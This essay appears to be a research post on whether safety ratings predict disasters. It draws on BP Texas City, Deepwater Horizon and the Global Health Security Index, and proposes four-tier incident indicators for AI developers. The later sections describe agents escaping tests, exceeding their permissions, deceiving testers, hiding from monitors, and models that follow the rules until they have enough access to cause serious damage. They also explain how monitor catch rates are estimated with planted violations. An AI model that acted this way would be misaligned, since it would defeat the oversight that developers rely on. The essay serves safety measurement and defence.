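The most obvious problem is that there are too few developers. If the true correlation between a rating and an outcome were −0.24, researchers would need about 130 developers for an 80% chance of detecting it. The AI Safety Index covers nine, so only a correlation of about 0.67 or stronger, in either direction, would be statistically significant. None of the overall results for nuclear plants or workplaces was that strong.

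Researchers could get around this by comparing units smaller than companies. Morrow and colleagues compared individual nuclear sites, several of which often belong to the same company. A large AI developer has many teams and runs thousands of tests. Embedded evaluators could record how many barriers surrounded each test and whether anyone was monitoring it live, then check whether agents escaped less often from better-protected tests. They could also survey staff anonymously about their managers' commitment to safety, which was the most reliable predictor in Beus and colleagues' analysis. These comparisons would show which practices work inside a company, but might not show which company is safest.

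Minor misbehaviour happens often enough to test predictions against. OpenAI could test its forecasts for ordinary conversations because even rare failures turn up often among millions of chats. But there have been perhaps only a few dozen known break-ins across the whole industry, depending on what one counts, and nobody has observed the release of an advanced system that isn't adequately aligned.

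Outside assessors' access to AI developers is improving but remains limited. INPO's teams can watch a nuclear plant's staff at work and read its records. OpenAI's first outside assessors had narrower tasks, and OpenAI approved the assessors and decided what they could see. No AI developer is known to pay more for insurance because of a bad inspection rating.

Stable technology may be the hardest condition to meet. The people who answered the nuclear survey in 2010 were mostly running the same reactors in 2011, yet several of the correlations changed considerably. Evidence collection for the summer 2026 Index closed in early June, and by December the leading companies had replaced the models it described. Indicators that depend on a particular model, such as its test results, will go out of date that quickly. How managers react when an employee wants to stop a test may change more slowly,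 which would make it worth measuring, but raters have hardly any information about it.

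## Why did organisations with good safety scores have disasters?

Disasters are too rare to study the way researchers have studied workplace injuries, so most evidence about them comes from investigations of single accidents. These investigations can't test whether an indicator predicts disasters, but they can show which figures managers watched beforehand and what managers concluded from them.

The cases here are a refinery explosion, an oil rig explosion and a pandemic. None involved AI, but they are relevant because they were rare and severe, like the deployment of an advanced system that isn't adequately aligned.

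### A falling injury rate at Texas City

On 23 March 2005, operators at BP's refinery in Texas City restarted a unit that makes ingredients for petrol. They pumped flammable liquid into a 170-foot tower for over three hours without letting any out. When the tower held 158 feet of liquid, its gauge showed 7.9 feet, and a separate high-level alarm had failed. The liquid overflowed, opened the relief valves and shot out of an open stack. An idling pickup truck probably ignited the vapour. The explosion injured 180 people and killed 15 contract workers in and around temporary trailers, some of which BP had placed only 121 feet from the equipment.

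By the figure managers watched most closely, the refinery had been getting safer. That figure was the recordable injury rate:

injuries × 200,000 / hours worked

The recordable injury rate is the number of injuries per 100 full-time workers per year. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007), the refinery's managers reported their "best ever" rate in July 2004. Three workers died there that year, but BP's rate counted a death the same as any other recordable injury. On 17 March 2005, six days before the explosion, the head of the refinery told supervisors that safety performance so far that year might be the best ever.

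Executives made decisions based on injury rates. BP's vice president for health and safety in refining told investigators that the company's leaders had considered intervening further at Texas City, but didn't because the rates had improved.

At the Chemical Safety Board's urging, BP also set up an independent panel to examine its five US refineries. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), known as the Baker Panel, found that BP had mistaken improving injury rates for a sign of acceptable process safety. The panel didn't think BP was unusual in this, because US workplace rules required companies to track injuries and little else.

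A company's injury rate can fall while its risk of a disaster rises. Suppose a refinery with 2,000 workers has 20 recordable injuries a year, a rate of 1 per 100 workers. A campaign about ladders, footwear and driving cuts that to 14, a rate of 0.7. Meanwhile, postponed repairs raise the yearly chance of an explosion that would kill 15 people from 1 in 200 to 1 in 50. Expected deaths from explosions quadruple, from 0.075 to 0.3 a year. But in 49 years out of 50 there is no explosion, and managers see only a 30% drop in the injury rate.

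BP had reason to know that figures such as days away from work are a poor guide to process safety. Three of its engineers, including the manager in charge of process safety at Texas City, wrote this in 2004 when they published the lessons from three serious incidents in 2000 at BP's Grangemouth refinery in Scotland.

### What other records showed

The refinery kept records that were much closer to the cause of the explosion.

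| Record at Texas City | 2002 | 2003 | 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaks and other losses of containment | 399 | 493 | 607 |
| Overdue equipment inspections | 2,105 | 1,641 | 1,788 |
| Process safety action items closed (target 90%) | 95% | not given | 79% |

Losses of containment, in which material escapes from the equipment holding it, rose by 52% in two years at BP's Texas City refinery. Better recording might explain some of the rise, but probably not much, because staff weren't reporting every incident for fear of the consequences, according to the refinery's own 2005 plan. The number was also high compared with BP's other four US refineries, which each seem to have had fewer than 100 a year. This comparison is rough because Texas City was far larger than some of them.

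The inspection figures are harder to interpret. Texas City had 8,050 overdue inspections in 2000, and the number fell by 78% by 2004, which looked like progress. But BP's Cherry Point refinery had none in any of those years, so by comparison the remaining backlog at Texas City was still a warning sign.

The Baker Panel also found that the refineries counted inspections differently. At Whiting, the total number of overdue inspections for 2004 was 945 if each overdue piping system counted once, but 60,030 individual points on the pipes were overdue for a thickness check. A rater comparing refineries could have put Whiting near the middle or far behind the others, depending on the definition.

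Budgets would also have been a warning sign, though a confusing one. Maintenance spending fell by 41% between 1992 and 1999, and an internal BP study in 2002 blamed such cuts for the refinery's poor condition. In late 2004 BP's refining leaders asked for another 25% cut, and the head of the refinery won back less than half of it. Yet maintenance spending had risen by 33% in 2003–2004, largely because equipment kept breaking down. Someone who saw only that increase might have thought BP was investing more in safety. Separate figures for planned maintenance and emergency repairs would have been more useful. A similar breakdown would make AI developers' safety budgets more useful, since they too may rise because of an incident.

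The role of cost-cutting in the explosion is partly disputed. The Chemical Safety Board listed cost-cutting among the organisational causes. BP agreed that the accident was preventable but questioned the basis for some of the Board's preliminary comments, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Federal probe cites budget cuts for BP plant blast*. The Baker Panel found too little information to say whether BP had ever deliberately withheld money from safety projects.

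In late 2004, consultants surveyed 1,080 employees and found an exceptional fear of catastrophic accidents. Workers thought managers worried too much about seat belts and too little about explosions. The refinery's safety plan, dated eight days before the explosion, included a warning that someone would probably be killed at the site within 12 to 18 months.

All of these look like clear predictions only with hindsight. The Baker Panel found serious weaknesses in process safety at all five refineries, but only Texas City had a disaster on this scale in 2005. From the records, BP could have worked out which refinery to worry about most, but not whether or when it would explode.

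### Paying people to improve a number

BP's bonuses gave managers a reason to care about the injury rate. Under the refinery's bonus plan, cost accounted for half of the payout and safety for 10%. In 2003–2004, the injury rate was the plan's only safety measure. BP increased the refinery's bonuses despite the three deaths in 2004.

The plan had included a measure of process safety, the share of safety action items that staff closed. BP removed it in 2003, and the closure rate fell from 95% in 2002 to 79% in 2004. The refinery's process safety manager linked the fall to this change. That is plausible, although budgets were also tight at the time.

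BP could have put the measure back, but with a bonus for closing items, staff might have marked them closed without fixing the problems. The Chemical Safety Board found that staff had ticked off critical steps of the start-up procedure without completing them, and had certified an outdated version of the procedure as current. BP employees who investigated a fire at the refinery in 2004 wrote that the incentives there might encourage people to hide mistakes.

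AI developers will have a similar incentive if customers or investors start to rely on safety grades.

### Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010, five years after Texas City, oil and gas surged up from BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico and exploded on the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon. The explosion and fire killed 11 people and injured 17, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016).

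The rig had gone seven years without an accident that caused a worker to miss a day of work. Managers from BP and from Transocean, the company that owned and ran the rig, were on board that day, partly to congratulate the crew on this record.

The Chemical Safety Board found that BP, Transocean, trade associations and US regulators had largely judged offshore safety by deaths and injuries (Process Engineering, *BP 'slipped and tripped' to Macondo disaster*, 2012). Cheryl MacKenzie, who led the investigation, saw an "eerie resemblance" to Texas City (Insurance Journal, 2012).

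According to EHS Today's *A Better Process Safety Management System Might Have Revealed Deepwater Horizon Deficiencies*, Transocean's 2004 study of the rig's major hazards produced 27 recommendations, almost all about personal safety. The company measured safety mainly by counting recordable injuries and by scoring how severe incidents could have been. After the disaster, it gave itself no credit on the injury measure, but senior managers still qualified for safety bonuses because of the severity score.

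A better warning came on 8 March, six weeks before the explosion, when the crew was slow to respond to a kick. A kick is an unwanted flow of oil, gas or other fluid into a well, and it can become a blowout if the crew doesn't control it in time. In slides on the investigation, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board notes that BP studied the event only as a geological problem, to reduce lost drilling time. The Board found evidence that Transocean hadn't made changes in response. Another Transocean crew had recently let oil or gas reach the floor of a North Sea rig, where it didn't ignite. Transocean wrote an advisory about this but didn't share it with the Deepwater Horizon's crew.

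How quickly a crew notices and controls a kick would have been a better indicator than the injury rate. Every blowout begins with a kick, while most of the injuries counted, such as falls and cut hands, have nothing to do with the well. Kicks are also much more common than blowouts, so a company with many rigs could collect enough data to compare crews.

Engineers and managers made several poor decisions about the well's design and testing, and might have made them whatever the safety indicators showed. But the injury record gave them no reason to reconsider.

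### The best-prepared country in the world

In October 2019, a few months before COVID-19 spread around the world, the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security published the first Global Health Security Index, which they developed with the Economist Intelligence Unit. The index scored 195 countries on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to epidemics. The United States came first with 83.5 out of 100, and the United Kingdom second with 77.9. Both were among the countries with the most reported COVID-19 deaths per person in 2020.

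Several early studies concluded that the Index had failed. Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues (2020) compared it with reported deaths per million people up to 1 July 2020 and found a correlation of about 0.31, so countries rated as better prepared tended to have more deaths. After they adjusted for other factors, the share of people aged 65 and over was significantly linked with deaths, but the Index was not. The Index correlated strongly (0.82) with the World Health Organization's Joint External Evaluation, another measure of preparedness, but neither predicted deaths. Abbey, Khalifa and colleagues (2020) found that the Index didn't predict how well the mostly rich members of the OECD responded. Aitken, Chin and colleagues found in *Rethinking pandemic preparation* (2020) that countries with higher scores tended to have a greater burden of COVID-19.

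These results are hard to interpret because rich countries, which tend to score well on the Index, also have older populations and record deaths more completely. The virus was far more likely to kill older people. An invented example with two countries shows how much difference age makes. In both countries, the virus kills 5% of infected people over 65 and 0.1% of younger ones.

| | Country A (high score) | Country B (low score) |
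|---|---|---|
| Share of people over 65 | 20% | 4% |
| Share infected | 10% | 20% |
| Deaths per million people | 1,080 | 592 |
| Share of deaths recorded | 95% | 20% |
| Recorded deaths per million | 1,026 | 118 |
| Deaths expected if each age group died at country A's rate | 1,080 | 296 |
| Actual deaths divided by expected deaths | 1 | 2 |

The virus infected twice as large a share of country B's people, but country B recorded only about a ninth as many deaths per million. A researcher using the recorded deaths would conclude that preparedness was useless or harmful. The last row corrects for age and unrecorded deaths and shows that country B did twice as badly.

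Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023) made a correction of this kind in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19 excess mortality*. They used estimates of excess deaths, meaning deaths above the normal number for the period, which include deaths that nobody recorded as COVID-19. They then adjusted for age, much as in the example, and controlled for national income. After these adjustments, countries with higher scores had lower mortality.

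This is the stronger analysis because it corrects two errors that would make well-prepared countries look worse, but it isn't conclusive. Many poor countries lack complete death records, so researchers have to model excess deaths, and estimates differ between models. The result held with estimates from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, but not with those from the World Health Organization or *The Economist*, which Ledesma and colleagues say depend more on reported deaths. Some of the team also worked for the organisations behind the Index. The fairest conclusion is that the early studies didn't show the Index was useless, and that there is moderate evidence it had some predictive value.

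Counts of AI break-ins leave out incidents that companies missed or kept quiet about, much as recorded COVID-19 deaths left out deaths that were not attributed to the virus. Excess deaths can be used to estimate the missing COVID-19 deaths, but nobody has an equivalent measure for AI break-ins.

Even if Ledesma and colleagues are right, the top-ranked country, the United States, still did badly. A correlation across many countries allows for large exceptions, and the United States had serious weaknesses that its overall score didn't reflect. For example, it ranked 175th out of 195 for access to healthcare.

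The Index also measured what countries had rather than how well they would use it. The United States ranked first for detecting and reporting epidemics, and its laboratories were among the best in the world. But in February 2020 its Centers for Disease Control and Prevention sent out faulty test kits, and federal rules slowed other laboratories that wanted to use their own tests. For several weeks the country could test very few people. Raters who credit AI developers for owning monitoring tools could likewise overrate developers that would not use them well.

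### Four tiers of warning

In its 2007 report on Texas City, the Chemical Safety Board called for wider use of process safety indicators. The American Petroleum Institute, the US oil industry's trade association, published a standard set of them as Recommended Practice 754 in April 2010, the month of the Deepwater Horizon explosion. The standard covers refineries and petrochemical plants, not drilling rigs.

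The standard has four tiers, from serious releases down to failures of routine work. Texas City's records contain examples that could have been counted in each tier before the explosion.

| Tier | What companies count | Examples from Texas City |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Releases with serious consequences, such as a death, an evacuation or a costly fire, and very large releases even if they hurt no one | In 2004, a burst furnace pipe caused $30 million of fire damage, and hot water and steam killed two workers |
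| 2 | Releases that are smaller or have less serious consequences | Some of the 607 losses of containment in 2004 |
| 3 | Challenges to the safety systems, such as exceeding a safe operating limit or needing a relief valve to open | In over three-quarters of start-ups in the previous five years, liquid in the tower rose above the range of its gauge |
| 4 | Failures of routine checks and management, such as late inspections, training or repairs | 1,788 overdue inspections in 2004, and only 79% of action items closed |

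Companies report Tier 1 and Tier 2 events publicly, using common definitions and rates per 200,000 hours worked, so that outsiders can compare one company with another. Tiers 3 and 4 are mainly for a site's own managers, because the right measures depend on the site's equipment.

The lower tiers provide much more data. If a refinery expects one Tier 1 event a year, it has a 26% chance of having two or more by luck alone, so one bad year is weak evidence that safety has worsened. If it expects 400 leaks and they occur independently, luck will rarely change the number by more than about 40. An increase from 399 to 607 is therefore clear evidence that leaks became more common, as long as staff record them the same way each year.

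More data helps only if the small events can lead to the large ones. Injury rates also provided plenty of data, but tripping on a hose doesn't lead to an overfilled tower. A level gauge going out of range is an early sign of overfilling, and Texas City's operators had seen this happen repeatedly without reporting it. Liquid or vapour had also escaped from the same stack in eight serious incidents before the explosion, but BP and the refinery's previous owner had investigated only two of them as safety incidents.

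One tier can also improve while another worsens. At Texas City, overdue inspections (Tier 4) fell between 2002 and 2004 while leaks rose. Managers who tracked only one tier could have drawn the wrong conclusion. Each company still has to check whether its lower tiers predict its upper ones.

### What the tiers might look like for AI

No AI developer is known to use a standard like this. The table only illustrates how one might work, with incidents as the outcome to predict.

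| Tier | Possible AI counterpart |
|---|---|
| 1 | An agent breaks into another organisation's systems, or causes serious loss to users |
| 2 | An agent gets past the limits set for it but does little harm, for example by reaching the internet without permission |
| 3 | A safeguard has to stop an agent, or a model deceives its testers more often than the developer's own limit allows |
| 4 | Staff review alerts late, run a risky test without live monitoring, or leave faults from an earlier incident unrepaired |

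Developers would need to report the first three tiers as rates, perhaps per million hours of agents' work, and agree on common definitions, to avoid the confusion over BP's inspections. An outside auditor could check a sample of the logs for events that staff had missed or classified too low.

Better monitoring could still make a careful developer look worse in Tier 3. One remedy is to plant violations, by running scripted actions that break the rules, and measure what share the monitoring system stops. Suppose it stops 40% of the planted violations and 200 real ones in one quarter. The total number of real violations is then about 200/0.4, or 500. After an upgrade, it stops 80% of the planted violations and 320 real ones, which implies a total of about 400. The raw count has risen by 60% even though agents are breaking the rules about 20% less often.

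That estimate is right only if real violations are as easy to catch as planted ones. A model that tries to hide what it is doing would be harder to catch than a script, so the developer would underestimate the problem.

The tiers also depend on smaller versions of serious failures happening first. At Texas City, liquid rose too high in the tower many times before the tower overflowed, and a careless agent will probably give similar warnings. A model that follows every rule until it has enough access to do serious damage would give no such warnings, so its developer could have very low counts in Tiers 2 and 3 right up to the first Tier 1 event.
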